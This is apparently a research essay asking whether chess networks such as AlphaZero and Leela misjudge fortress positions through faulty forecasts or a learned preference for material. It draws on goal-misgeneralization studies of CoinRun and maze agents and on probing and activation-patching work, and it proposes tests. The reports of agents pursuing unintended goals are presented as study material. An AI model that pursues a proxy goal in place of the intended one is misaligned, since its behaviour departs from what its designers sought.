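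The move counter, which tracks progress towards a draw under the 50-move rule, explains the last two positions. The puzzles originally began with the counter at 0, and Zahavy and colleagues added copies starting at 20, 40, 60 and 80. From 80, a blocked game ends after 20 more single moves, so the network gets a clear example of the position leading to a draw. Two earlier changes, adding intermediate puzzle positions and making the choice of moves more random, had improved the Challenge score but left the Penrose score at 96.23%.

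Varying the counter makes the result easier to learn without changing how much a win is worth. This fits the wrong-forecast explanation well, though the extra draws would also help remove a bonus for material.

### Fortresses of an unfamiliar kind

The scores on positions left out of training are more informative. When Zahavy and colleagues split the set at random, AlphaZero solved 15 of the 17 positions it hadn't trained on. A network that called every position a draw would do about as well, so this score is not strong evidence of generalization.

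The other split removed Penrose's best-known position and all its variations from training. Fifteen of those 17 positions are draws, so a network that had learned to evaluate every strange, blocked position as a draw would have scored 88%. AlphaZero solved two of the 17, so it had learned something much narrower from the other 36 positions than "blocked positions are drawn".

This failure is also evidence against one version of the goal reading, in which the network forecasts correctly and adds a fixed bonus for each point of material. One of the 36 training positions is a draw in which White leads by 24 points. To pass there, a network with correct forecasts would need a bonus below

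0.5 / 24 ≈ 0.021 per point

With a bonus that small, it would also pass any drawn position with a smaller lead. Six draws in the unfamiliar family have smaller leads, from 6 to 23 points. AlphaZero solved only two positions in the family, so it failed on at least four of these six.

The calculation assumes that AlphaZero had learned to judge the 24-point position. Zahavy and colleagues don't report its score on the training positions in this split, but when it practised from the whole set, it solved 51 of 53. The calculation also leaves out finished draws, which could have reduced the effect of a bonus more in one position than in another.

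A more complicated preference could still explain the result. The network may have stopped favouring extra bishops in the blockades it had practised but still favoured queens and rooks elsewhere. Like the position-by-position bonuses discussed earlier, a preference this specific predicts little more than a list of mistaken forecasts would. Mistaken forecasts are a simpler explanation, because the network can know why one blockade holds without knowing that another does.

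### Coins in unusual places

Training produced a similar repair in CoinRun, a recognized case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When that share was just 2%, the agents were much less likely to run past the coin to the end of the level. Larger shares reduced the problem further.

The researchers separately counted failures of capability, in which an agent died or got stuck without reaching either the coin or the end of the level. As a baseline, they also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, so they weren't ignoring it completely.

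The repair doesn't show whether the random coins corrected an agent's desire to reach the end of the level or its false expectation of reward there. In the agent that Langosco and colleagues examined more closely, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They call the behaviour goal misgeneralization, but that estimate is a false forecast of reward when the coin is somewhere else. The experiment with different shares of random coins measured only what the agents did, so it doesn't show how their forecasts changed.

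A small number of exceptions isn't always enough. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. After training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the training by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

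The random coins in CoinRun could appear anywhere the agent could reach, so placing them in even 2% of levels gave it examples of every kind of placement in the test. The small regions in the maze and the 36 fortresses from which AlphaZero practised didn't cover every kind of situation in their tests. Training on exceptions seems to work best when they cover the situations the system will later face, whether it has to correct a belief or a goal.

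### What a successful repair can prove

A simplified network shows why successful retraining doesn't identify the original fault. Suppose its value for a fortress is

v = F + k · m

where F is its forecast for this position, m is the material lead and k is a bonus per point that applies to every position. Training on a draw reduces the squared error v², and one small step of size η changes the two parts by

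ΔF = −2ηv

Δk = −2ηvm

Both parts change, regardless of which one was wrong. With a lead of 6 points, the change to k affects the value 36 times as much as the change to F.

Suppose the network starts with no material bonus but wrongly forecasts 0.8. If it trains on this fortress alone, it ends with F ≈ 0.78 and k ≈ −0.13. The value is now correct, but only because a new penalty on material cancels the forecast, which is almost as wrong as before.

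A real network doesn't have such neatly separated parts. The negative bonus would also make it underrate winning positions, so ordinary games would correct the bonus. Zahavy and colleagues provided that correction by starting half of the games from the normal opening position. Even so, the example shows that a correct value after training doesn't prove that training repaired the part that was wrong.

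A higher score on fortresses doesn't rule out a second goal either. In a separate experiment, Zahavy and colleagues trained ten players within one network without using the puzzles. One player was rewarded only for results. Each of the other nine also earned a reward for keeping its pieces, on average, on different squares from its most similar teammate's. With 100 million simulations, the player trained only on results solved 50.3% of the Penrose set, while 54.7% of the set, including both of Penrose's own positions, was solved by at least one of the ten.

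The team of players had the advantage of ten attempts, but some of its extra solutions came from players with a goal besides winning. The researchers wrote this goal themselves and gave it a separate value output, so anyone could tell how much of a player's evaluation came from expected results and how much from the placement of its pieces. Ordinary AlphaZero has only one value output, so retraining it leaves the cause of an error uncertain.

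Researchers could check how retraining on fortresses affects ordinary positions in which one side is a knight ahead but the other has enough of an attack to make the chances even. If retraining removed a bonus of 0.133 per point, the value for the side with the knight should fall by about 0.4. If retraining only taught the network that certain blockades hold, the value should hardly change.

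## Choices that set material against winning

The two explanations predict different moves when an engine correctly expects one move to win and another to draw with more material. An engine whose only fault is poor forecasting would play the winning move, while one that favours material strongly enough over winning would take the draw.

How strongly it must favour material depends on the position. If an engine adds a bonus of k per point to a correct forecast, it chooses the draw only when

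k · d > 1

where d is the number of extra points in the drawn line. A position where the drawing move captures a queen (d = 9) reveals a k above 0.11, while one that captures a rook (d = 5) reveals only a k above 0.2. Weaker preferences should appear when several moves win, because even a small bonus could then decide between them.

Most of the existing evidence comes from ordinary games, where observers rarely know what the engine expected.

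### Sacrifices by AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero learned the value of material before it learned to sacrifice it. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared versions from early in training. After 16,000 training steps, AlphaZero evaluated material crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. After 32,000 steps, it evaluated material well but seemed to underestimate the long-term sacrifices that the 64,000-step version made against it. After 128,000 steps, it sometimes accepted such sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material.

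These sacrifices show that AlphaZero doesn't put material above everything else, but they don't rule out a smaller bonus for material. With a k of 0.05, an engine would still give up a knight for any attack that raised its value estimate by more than 0.15. Ruling out a small bonus would require sacrifices that gained very little, and Kramnik's comparison was qualitative. Taking material is also often correct, as in the games in which AlphaZero accepted a sacrifice and won.

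In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), AlphaZero played a chess variant in which players may capture their own pieces. It used these captures to gain the initiative, and in one game it gave up its own bishop in defence. In another, it moved a bishop to b7 so that one of its pawns could capture the bishop and then promote on b8. That plan gives up 3 points of material and gains 8, so an engine that valued only material would also favour it. If an engine predicts that it will regain the material, a sacrifice isn't evidence against the view that its goal is material rather than winning.

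Unsound sacrifices are better evidence for telling a wrong forecast from a wrong goal. The ChessBase article *Leela Chess Zero* describes an early version of Leela as readily giving up pawns and more for active play, and questions whether all of these sacrifices were correct. A strong preference for material should make an engine hold on to too much of it, so an engine that gives up too much has more likely overestimated its attack.

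### Margin and victory in Go

In Go, the player with more points wins, by any margin. Large leads and wins go together in training, so a network trained only on results could learn to pursue large leads for their own sake. Such programs seem not to have done so. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), they choose suboptimal moves when ahead and often win by a small margin.

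Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, measured this on a small 9×9 Go board. They compared Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, with their own program, SAI, which estimates the score and can aim for a larger margin. Each played 200 games against the same weak network, and Leela Zero won all 200 while SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

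SAI's formula for the chance of winning explains why a program might waste points. Leaving aside the compensation that White receives for moving second, the chance of winning with x bonus points is

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where α is the expected lead and β measures how certain it is. If β is 1, a lead of 10 points gives a 99.995% chance of winning and a lead of 5 points gives 99.3%. A move that throws away 5 points therefore costs less than one percentage point. People often say that such programs give up territory to secure the win, but the wasted points needn't buy any safety. The program may barely distinguish between the moves.

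Morandin and colleagues also showed that pursuing points can make a program win less often. At its most extreme setting, SAI treats every position as evenly balanced and tries to gain every point it can. Playing White against the weakest network, SAI's strong networks won 97.2% of games at the normal setting and 80.8% at the extreme one. Their average margin in the games they won rose from 7.5 to 31.2 points.

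If a chess engine has the wrong goal, it should give up wins for material, much as the Go program SAI gave up wins for points. But the researchers made SAI do this by changing what it assumed about the score, without changing the definition of a win, so SAI was acting on a false forecast. An engine that trades wins for material could be doing the same, so a test has to check the engine's forecast before interpreting its move.

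KataGo's programmers took the other route and gave it an explicit preference for points. As *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains, its search maximizes the reward for winning plus a separate reward

u_score(x) = c · f((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ sets the centre of the curve and b is the width of the board. The function f stays between −1 and 1, and c was first 0.5 and later 0.4. This reward may contribute to KataGo's tendency to favour captures, so the tendency is poor evidence about programs trained only to win.

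### Pieces given away in won endings

A chess network trained only on results isn't rewarded for winning quickly, since a win on move 200 counts as much as one on move 40. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018), Oliver Brausch, who wrote the engine OliThink, complained that Leela sacrificed pieces for nothing in won endings and played properly only when a draw under the 50-move rule was near.

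Brausch posted a game from 8 May 2020 in which Leela beat Stockfish 11. He considered it won from move 40, but checkmate came on move 192. On move 135, Leela promoted its last pawn to a rook instead of a queen. Eight moves later it let the black king take its knight, which left Leela with a king and rook against a lone king. Checkmate came 97 single moves after that capture, just within the 100 allowed by the fifty-move rule.

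Leela's evaluation was +41 just before it lost the knight and +70 on its next move, probably because the capture had restarted the 50-move count. The evaluations exaggerate small differences near a certain win. The next version of Leela converts its searched value q into hundredths of a pawn using

90 × tan(1.5637541897 × q)

On that formula, both evaluations correspond to a q of about 0.99 or more.

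For an engine with a k of just 0.01, losing the knight should have lowered the score by about 0.03, more than the gap between 0.99 and certainty. Leela lost it anyway, which is evidence against even a small fixed bonus in won positions. It is weaker evidence against a bonus that shrinks as a win becomes certain, because at a value of 0.99 such a bonus would add almost nothing for an extra knight.

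Leela's habit of giving up material in winning endgames had a different cause. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) explains that with seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, Leela would sometimes sacrifice material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, because the search treated that as a 100% chance. But Leela could consult the tablebase only for positions immediately after a capture or pawn move, so it then had to find the win without the tablebase's help, and it sometimes drew or lost.

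Leela gave up material to raise its evaluation from 99% to 100%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that its only goal was winning, because the 100% came from the tablebase, which contains no material bonus. The tablebase's exact score of 1 beats the network's value of 0.99 even if part of the 0.99 is a bonus for material.

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) later announced support for a "moves left" output, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would lead the search to choose shorter wins and shuffle pieces less. They also hoped to use it in training games so that new networks would learn to avoid shuffling even without it. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the default settings limit the bonus for a shorter win to 0.03 and apply it only when the value is above 0.80 or below −0.80.

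Karlson Pfannschmidt wrote in the thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* that suitable settings made Leela favour the quickest win and shuffle much less. In *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson said the moves-left output didn't seem to make Leela stronger but did reduce its "trolling" in endings. A preference worth at most 0.03 can evidently change how an engine wins. A material bonus of that size should also have a visible effect, because the engine would keep its spare pieces. The comparison is imperfect because the search adds the moves-left bonus to the value, and the network's ceiling of 1 doesn't limit that bonus.

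Rybka showed the opposite failure with king and rook against king, where it sometimes kept its material but didn't win. As described earlier, it failed to mate in 19 of 100 games when it searched 10 single moves ahead. When Guid and Bratko limited the same program to 2 single moves, it won every game, and in fewer moves on average, so the failures at 10 don't show that it valued keeping an extra rook over winning.

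The 2-move games began from randomly chosen positions and the 10-move games from positions with a mate in 16, so the comparison isn't exact. The evaluations still suggest that Rybka failed to win because it had no way to choose between equally rated moves. It valued the rook at every depth, but from a depth of 4 upwards it gave every winning position the same score unless the search reached checkmate. In the 2-move games, the evaluations tended to rise during play, which gave Rybka a basis for choosing moves.

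### Sacrifices to avoid the 50-move rule

Some engines sacrifice material to restart the count as the 50-move limit approaches. H. G. Muller, who wrote the engine Joker, described this in OneTrickPony's *Idea for recognizing fortress/encouraging progress*, a TalkChess thread from 2013 or later. He found that engines that take account of the limit make these "pointless sacrifices" in drawn positions they have misjudged, and often turn the draw into a loss.

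An engine that favours material has the same reason to sacrifice as one that favours winning, because the search scores a finished draw as 0 however many pieces remain. The behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show that the engine favours winning over material. Suppose White is 6 points ahead in a dead draw, correctly predicts a draw and has a k of 0.133. Continuing to shuffle leads to a score of 0. Giving up a knight restarts the fifty-move count and leaves a lead of 3 points, worth 0.4, so White gives up the knight to keep credit for the rest of its lead.

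An engine with no bonus would also sacrifice if it wrongly estimated a 40% chance of winning afterwards. If it forecast a draw either way, it would gain nothing by sacrificing. The sacrifice therefore shows that the evaluation is faulty, but not whether the forecast or the goal is wrong. Muller's engines also had hand-written evaluations, which count material explicitly.

OneTrickPony posted a position in which the engine Houdini, playing Black, did not sacrifice its queen. Black was far ahead, but a locked chain of pawns kept its pieces out, and it could break through only by giving up the queen for a pawn. Houdini rated Black 12 points ahead after the sacrifice and 21 points ahead if it waited, so it kept the queen. Muller suggested dividing the evaluation by 8 or 16 whenever the pawns were locked in this way. Waiting would then score less than 3 points, so a better judgement of the blockade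 would be enough to make Houdini give up the queen, with no change to its piece values.

### A test using known wins and draws

A decisive test would use tablebase positions that offer a choice between a short win with less material and a draw with more. In a simple example, White has a king on h6 and knights on e5 and f6, and Black has a king on h8 and a queen on d5. White, to move, can checkmate by moving the e5 knight to g6, which leaves White 3 points behind. Taking the queen with the other knight instead leaves two knights against a lone king, a draw with White 6 points ahead, so d is 9.

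In most of the test positions, checkmate should be a few moves away, so that the network has to evaluate both lines. The drawn line should be easy to defend, because otherwise a high value might be a fair forecast of games between fallible players. Each test position also needs a control from the same type of ending, in which the drawing move gains no material. If the engine errs equally often on both, material isn't causing the errors.

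The next step is to check the network's forecasts. Leela has separate outputs for win, draw and loss, so the check can keep only the positions in which Leela assigns, say, at least 95% to the correct result after each move. This can reveal a preference in the policy but not one in the value, because Leela's value is calculated from the same outputs. When those outputs are right, the value is right too and is higher for the winning move.

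Testing the value requires a separate forecast. Researchers could freeze the network and train a small extra output on other positions to predict results from the network's internal activity. If this output correctly predicted a draw while the value remained high, the network would contain information about the draw that its value did not reflect. The extra output would have to be simple, because otherwise it might compute the result itself.

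The engine would then choose a move in three ways. The first uses the policy alone and plays its most probable move. The second uses the value alone, evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the move that leaves the opponent worst off. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes this method. The third is a normal search, run at several lengths.

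Ruoss and colleagues show that the networks play well enough for such a test in all three settings. In their tournament, AlphaZero had an Elo rating of 1777 with its policy alone, 1992 with its value alone and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. Leela's ratings in the same settings were 2292, 2418 and 2858.

The table gives the predictions for positions where the separate forecast is correct and d is large enough to reveal the preference. It splits the goal reading in two because a preference for material could be in the value or only in the policy.

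| How the engine chooses | Forecast reading | Goal reading: preference in the value | Goal reading: preference only in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare policy | Win, unless habit interferes | Usually material, because the policy learned from searches that used this value | Material |
| Value alone | Win | Material | Win |
| Short search | Win | Material, unless the search finds the checkmate and enough finished draws | Material at first, then the win |
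| Search that reaches the end of both lines | Win | Win | Win |

Positions that fail the forecast check are useful for comparison. If wrong forecasts explain the engine's choices, it should often take the material in these positions but not in those where its forecast is correct. If a wrong goal explains them, it should take the material in both kinds of position.

### What could distort the result

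The most serious problem with interpreting the bare policy's choices is that they may come from habit. In the Saavedra position, a famous study, White has a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4. Promoting to a rook wins, but promoting to a queen lets Black force a draw by offering the rook on c4, because taking it is stalemate. A policy that chose the queen might favour material, or it might have learned that promoting to a queen is nearly always right.

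A policy can also be wrong when the value is right. In one position studied by Haque and colleagues, Leela's policy gave a drawing queen move a probability of 10.65% and a winning one 9.74%. The value was 0.35 for the winning move and 0.01 for the drawing move, and the search soon chose the win. To distinguish a habit of capturing or promoting from a broader preference for material, some test positions should let the engine gain or keep material with a quiet move, since the habit wouldn't explain an error there.

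Unfamiliar positions could cause errors of any kind. In a later part of the thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020), Brausch reported that Leela made odd pawn moves when a game started with the pieces on unusual squares. Control positions with the same pieces would show how much of the error rate comes from unfamiliarity.

A choice between moves that a network rates equally can also look like a preference. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster pointed out that Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero treated all the drawing moves as equal, so its choice is weak evidence of a preference. Each test position should therefore have only one winning move, and only a move that gives up the win should count as an error.

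Some of Leela's settings would directly change the engine's preferences, so researchers would have to switch off its tablebases, its moves-left bonus and its "contempt" setting, which simulates a rating advantage over the opponent. They would also have to keep the score for a draw at 0.

There seems to be no published test of this kind, although a thesis or forum post could contain one. Haque and colleagues came closest when they compared Leela's policy alone with its search. Their positions included king and pawn against king and rook, the same ending as the Saavedra position. In about 5.5 million of these positions, the strong network's policy made 13,227 mistakes, and a search of 400 simulations made 196. The researchers didn't count how many of those mistakes gained material.

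## What the network's internals show, and what follows for finding learned objectives

Researchers can inspect the long computation that turns a board position into an evaluation, and several groups have found information about material inside chess networks. It is harder to tell whether a network uses this information to predict results or favours material for its own sake, because the information could look the same in both cases.

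### How material appears in AlphaZero's layers

A network like AlphaZero's turns a position into a list of internal numbers, called activations, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. To find out what a layer contains, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that reads some fact about the position from that layer's activations. The team behind *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used linear probes, which take a weighted sum:

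g(z) = wᵀz + b

Here z stands for the 16,384 activations at the end of a layer. The researchers chose w and b to match a concept, such as the difference in material, on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the probe on other positions. A penalty on large weights made each probe rely on only a few activations.

The probes could recover either side's piece count from any layer at any stage of training, and even from the input, which marks where every piece stands. They could recover the difference between the two counts only after training, and more easily from deeper layers, so AlphaZero had apparently learned to compute which side was ahead in pieces.

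Stockfish 8's material score, which also depends on where the pieces stand, showed the opposite trend. In well-trained networks, the probes predicted it most accurately from an early layer and less accurately from later ones. The researchers suggest that concepts like this are intermediate steps in the network's computation and probably don't feed directly into the policy or the value. If so, the network doesn't compute the value by simply adding credit for that score at the end.

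But a linear probe can miss information that is still there. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. The rebuilt position showed correctly whether White had a queen, so the 32 numbers must have contained that fact. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting the queen from those numbers. The results of a more complex probe better reflected the information they contained.

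The AlphaZero team also measured how material relates to the value itself. They approximated the value v with

v̂ = tanh(wᵀc + b)

where c lists the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and AlphaZero's own value output ends with the same function. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the usual piece values. A second version used broader concepts. In that one, material began to predict the value at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered only from 32,000.

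These weights are not evidence of a preference. A network that only forecasts results would also give the queen a large weight, because the side with an extra queen usually wins.

A material bonus would probably be added before the final tanh, so it would have less effect on positions the network already considers nearly won. Suppose the network added 0.18 per point of material at that stage. A lead of 6 points would raise a correctly judged draw from 0 to about 0.8, but it would raise a position already valued at 0.95 only to 0.99. Leela's habit of giving away pieces in won endings therefore doesn't rule out such a bonus.

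### Material in Stockfish's network

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson compared the network in Stockfish 14.1 with the hand-written evaluation that the program still contained. They calculated how much each hand-written concept helped explain each evaluation across 100,000 positions, averaging over the possible combinations with other concepts. The table shows four of the thirteen concepts.

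| Concept | Share of the network's evaluation explained | Share of the hand-written evaluation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

"Winnable" lowers the score in certain endings that are hard to win despite extra material, such as those with bishops on opposite colours. Compared with the hand-written evaluation, the network gave less weight to material and more to this correction. The correction was also more than four times as readable from the output of the network's first layer as from the input.

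A network that treats material as evidence about the result should learn to discount it in endings where it rarely leads to a win. A fixed preference for material would give the side with more pieces the same credit in those endings as elsewhere. The finding therefore favours the wrong-forecast explanation, although the network could have learned the discount and still kept a small fixed bonus for material. The thirteen concepts together leave at least a quarter of the variation in the network's evaluations unexplained.

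In the 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson tested how much a network depends on a concept. They retrained Stockfish's network without any positions in which the concept occurred, then had the new version play 9,000 games against the normal one. Removing every position in which only one side had a queen lowered the network's rating by 31.6 Elo points. Removing those in which only one side had a pair of bishops lowered it by 21.7, and the equivalent removal for knights lowered it by 10.0. Probes had detected the bishop and knight concepts almost equally well, so how well a probe detects a concept is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

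The retrained network valued the queen at only about half a pawn less than normal, even though it had never seen a position in which only one side had a queen. It must have learned most of the queen's value from other kinds of position. In the same way, a network could overrate a queen in an unfamiliar fortress by applying a value it learned elsewhere, without favouring queens for their own sake.

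### Look-ahead within a single pass

A material count would matter less if the network could work out what the pieces will do. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's policy network can work out some of this without search. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In many of these, the first move sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's next move punishes the capture.

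Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the same position, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. If the output changes, the copied activations contained information that the network was using.

Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important square was the one where the player's second move would land. Patching it in one layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A simple probe could also predict the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

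So a network can give up material because it represents the follow-up, even in a single forward pass. But looking three single moves ahead is far too little to establish that a fortress will hold. Jenner and colleagues also studied only the policy, so their results don't explain how Leela arrives at its value. Evidence of look-ahead also doesn't show which outcomes a network favours, because the same mechanism could help it find a checkmate or win a queen.

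AlphaZero's evaluations also show signs of look-ahead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a probe trained to predict Stockfish's score from one of the network's middle layers, and examines the probe's largest errors. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. The layer seems to have represented the capture before it happened. Anyone looking for a "material signal" therefore has to distinguish the material on the board from the material the network predicts will be there soon.

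### What separate outputs can reveal

Leela's value output produces a score each for a win, a draw and a loss, and converts them into probabilities:

P(win) = eʷ / (eʷ + eᵈ + eˡ)

Here w, d and l are the scores for a win, a draw and a loss. If the network had only one output, a material bonus would shift its evaluation of a dead draw as much as its evaluation of a balanced position that either side could win. A confident forecast of a draw is much harder to shift when there are three outputs.

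Suppose White leads by 6 points of material in a fortress, and the network correctly gives a draw 99% and a win and a loss 0.5% each. To raise the value to 0.8, a bonus would have to add about 6.7 to the score for a win, or 1.1 per point of material. The table shows what a bonus of that size would do in ordinary positions where the side with less material has an attack that makes the chances even.

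| Correct win, draw and loss chances | Material lead | Chances after the bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 99%, 0.5% | 6 points | 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.8 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 point | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.4 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 3 points | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.9 |

An engine with this bonus would treat an extra knight as almost decisive even when the opponent's attack fully made up for it. Leela could hardly play as well as it does if it misjudged common positions so badly. So if one of its networks rates a fortress at 0.8, the cause is unlikely to be a uniform bonus added to a confident, correct forecast of a draw. A smaller bonus could produce the same 0.8 if the forecast were less certain, but then the poor forecast would be part of the error.

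Researchers could also train an output u to predict the value's own squared error, (z − v)², where z is the result of the game. Suppose v is 0.8 because the network expects White to win 80% of such games and draw the rest. The expected squared error is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

If the position is certain to be drawn, the squared error is 0.64. A u near 0.16 would suggest that nothing in the network contradicts its 80% forecast. A u near 0.64 would suggest that the network contains information about the draw that its value does not reflect, as the goal reading predicts.

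The size of the error doesn't show its direction, though. A 19% chance that White loses would also produce an expected squared error of about 0.64. So researchers would need to read u together with the draw probability or a separately trained forecast. They would also need to check that u is accurate on fortresses, since an output trained on ordinary games may be as unreliable there as the value is.

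### Changing the material signal without changing the board

The most obvious way to test what a piece contributes is to remove it. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of a piece x in a position P as

v_x = E(P) − E(P∖x)

where E is an engine's evaluation and P∖x is the position without the piece. They trained a network to predict these differences. For a black bishop on g7, it gave 4.5 pawns when White's pawns blocked the bishop's diagonal and 9.5 when the bishop was active. The measure captures far more than material, because removing a piece also opens lines, exposes squares and changes which moves are legal.

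To isolate the material count, researchers would have to change it inside the network and leave the board as it is. The studies described so far stop short of this, but they supply most of the tools. If a probe with weights w reads the material difference, the smallest change to the activations that alters its reading by δ points is

Δz = δw / ‖w‖²

For a fortress with a queen against a bishop, setting δ to −6 would make the probe's output indicate equal material, even though the queen was still on the board. The network would then finish its computation from the altered activations.

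The researchers would record the value, the policy and a separate forecast before and after the change. They could produce the forecast by training a small extra output after the altered layer, as in the proposed test of choices between material and winning. Its training positions should include as many draws as wins at every material lead. Otherwise the extra output would learn that material predicts winning, and its forecast would fall whatever the original network was doing.

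The test positions should include fortresses, won positions with the same material, and positions from that choice test. The table lists the main possible outcomes of lowering the material signal.

| What changes | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The network doesn't use this signal, or it has another copy |
| The forecast and the value fall together | Material serves as evidence about the result |
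| The value falls and the forecast stays the same | The value contains a bonus for material |
| The chosen move changes, but the forecast and value of each move stay the same | The policy contains a preference for material or a habit linked to it |

If the forecast and the value fall together, a comparison between positions could test whether the network treats material as evidence of a win. If it does, the effect should be strong where extra material usually wins and close to zero with two knights against a lone king, where extra material doesn't win. An effect of the same size in both would look more like a bonus for material that also affects the forecast. A network might show some of each pattern, since it can use material as evidence and also favour it for its own sake.

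Changing a network's activations can also damage it, and the damage can be mistaken for a result. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* warns that such changes may push a network far from anything in its training and make its later computations incoherent. Random changes of the same size would show how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. Researchers could also copy in activations from a real position with different material, as Jenner and colleagues did with their altered puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that this copying is simpler with a version of Leela's network adjusted to see only the current position, because nobody has to invent a game history for the altered position.

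A null result would also need careful interpretation. Pálsson and Björnsson cite earlier work in which later layers recovered information that researchers had removed, and other work in which removing the intended feature also destroyed useful ones.

Finer tools may help with both problems. Monroe and colleagues broke down the activity of two layers of a chess network into 8,192 features and traced each feature's activity to particular squares. Many features matched familiar tactics, such as forks and pins. If researchers had similar features for material, they could reduce the credit for one locked-out queen without changing how the network counts the other pieces. However, these features come from the middle layers of a model trained to predict human moves, and the team didn't trace them to a value output.

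### Actions that don't follow the value

Even a complete account of the value output might not explain what an agent does. The clearest example is the CoinRun agent, which Langosco and colleagues trained using a learned critic and a learned actor. The critic estimates future reward, and the actor selects actions. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the trained actor doesn't use them to select actions.

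The critic gave its highest values to states in which the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made that wall permeable. An actor pursuing those high-value states should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right, through the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it.

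Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function, so an agent could do the wrong thing even with a perfect forecast inside it.

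The policy and value outputs of an AlphaZero-type network can also contradict each other. The training loss rewards accuracy in both but has no term that makes them agree. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues studied the consequences in noughts and crosses, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. In standard noughts and crosses, the smallest of the three, they could check every legal position. AlphaZero learned to play that game perfectly with search, yet its value was badly wrong in many positions. In some, the policy chose the winning move while the value predicted a loss.

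The worst value errors came in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. To find more such errors in the larger games, the researchers repeatedly forced AlphaZero to play the move it rated worst. They found more than 50,000 Connect Four endgame positions with large value errors. The average squared error was 2.36, or a typical error of about 1.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. As with Kong and colleagues' Connect Four results, a preference for material can't explain these errors.

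Grupen and colleagues measured the contradiction by building a second policy from the values of the positions after each move. This policy gives each move a probability proportional to e raised to the value of the resulting position. They then calculated how far the real policy diverged from it. The divergence averaged 0.975 on the difficult Connect Four positions, and it would be 0 if the two policies were identical.

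That number overstates the disagreement. Values can't go above 1 or below −1, so the second policy is always fairly even. If one of seven moves wins and the other six lose, perfectly accurate values give the winning move a probability of only 0.55. A policy that correctly gives it a probability of 1 then has a divergence of 0.59, although policy and value agree on the best move. Individual positions in which the policy wins but the value predicts a loss are better evidence of disagreement.

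One of their comparisons suggests that better forecasts don't automatically make the policy agree with them. When the researchers started AlphaZero's training games from random positions, its values became very accurate, but by their measure the policy and the values still disagreed considerably. The disagreement shrank when they had AlphaZero choose some of its training moves from its values instead of its search.

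In chess, Sandmann and colleagues found a more specific conflict. They converted the activations at each layer of Leela's policy network into move probabilities, as though the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move the highest probability but the final output preferred a different one. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the same network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move its policy preferred.

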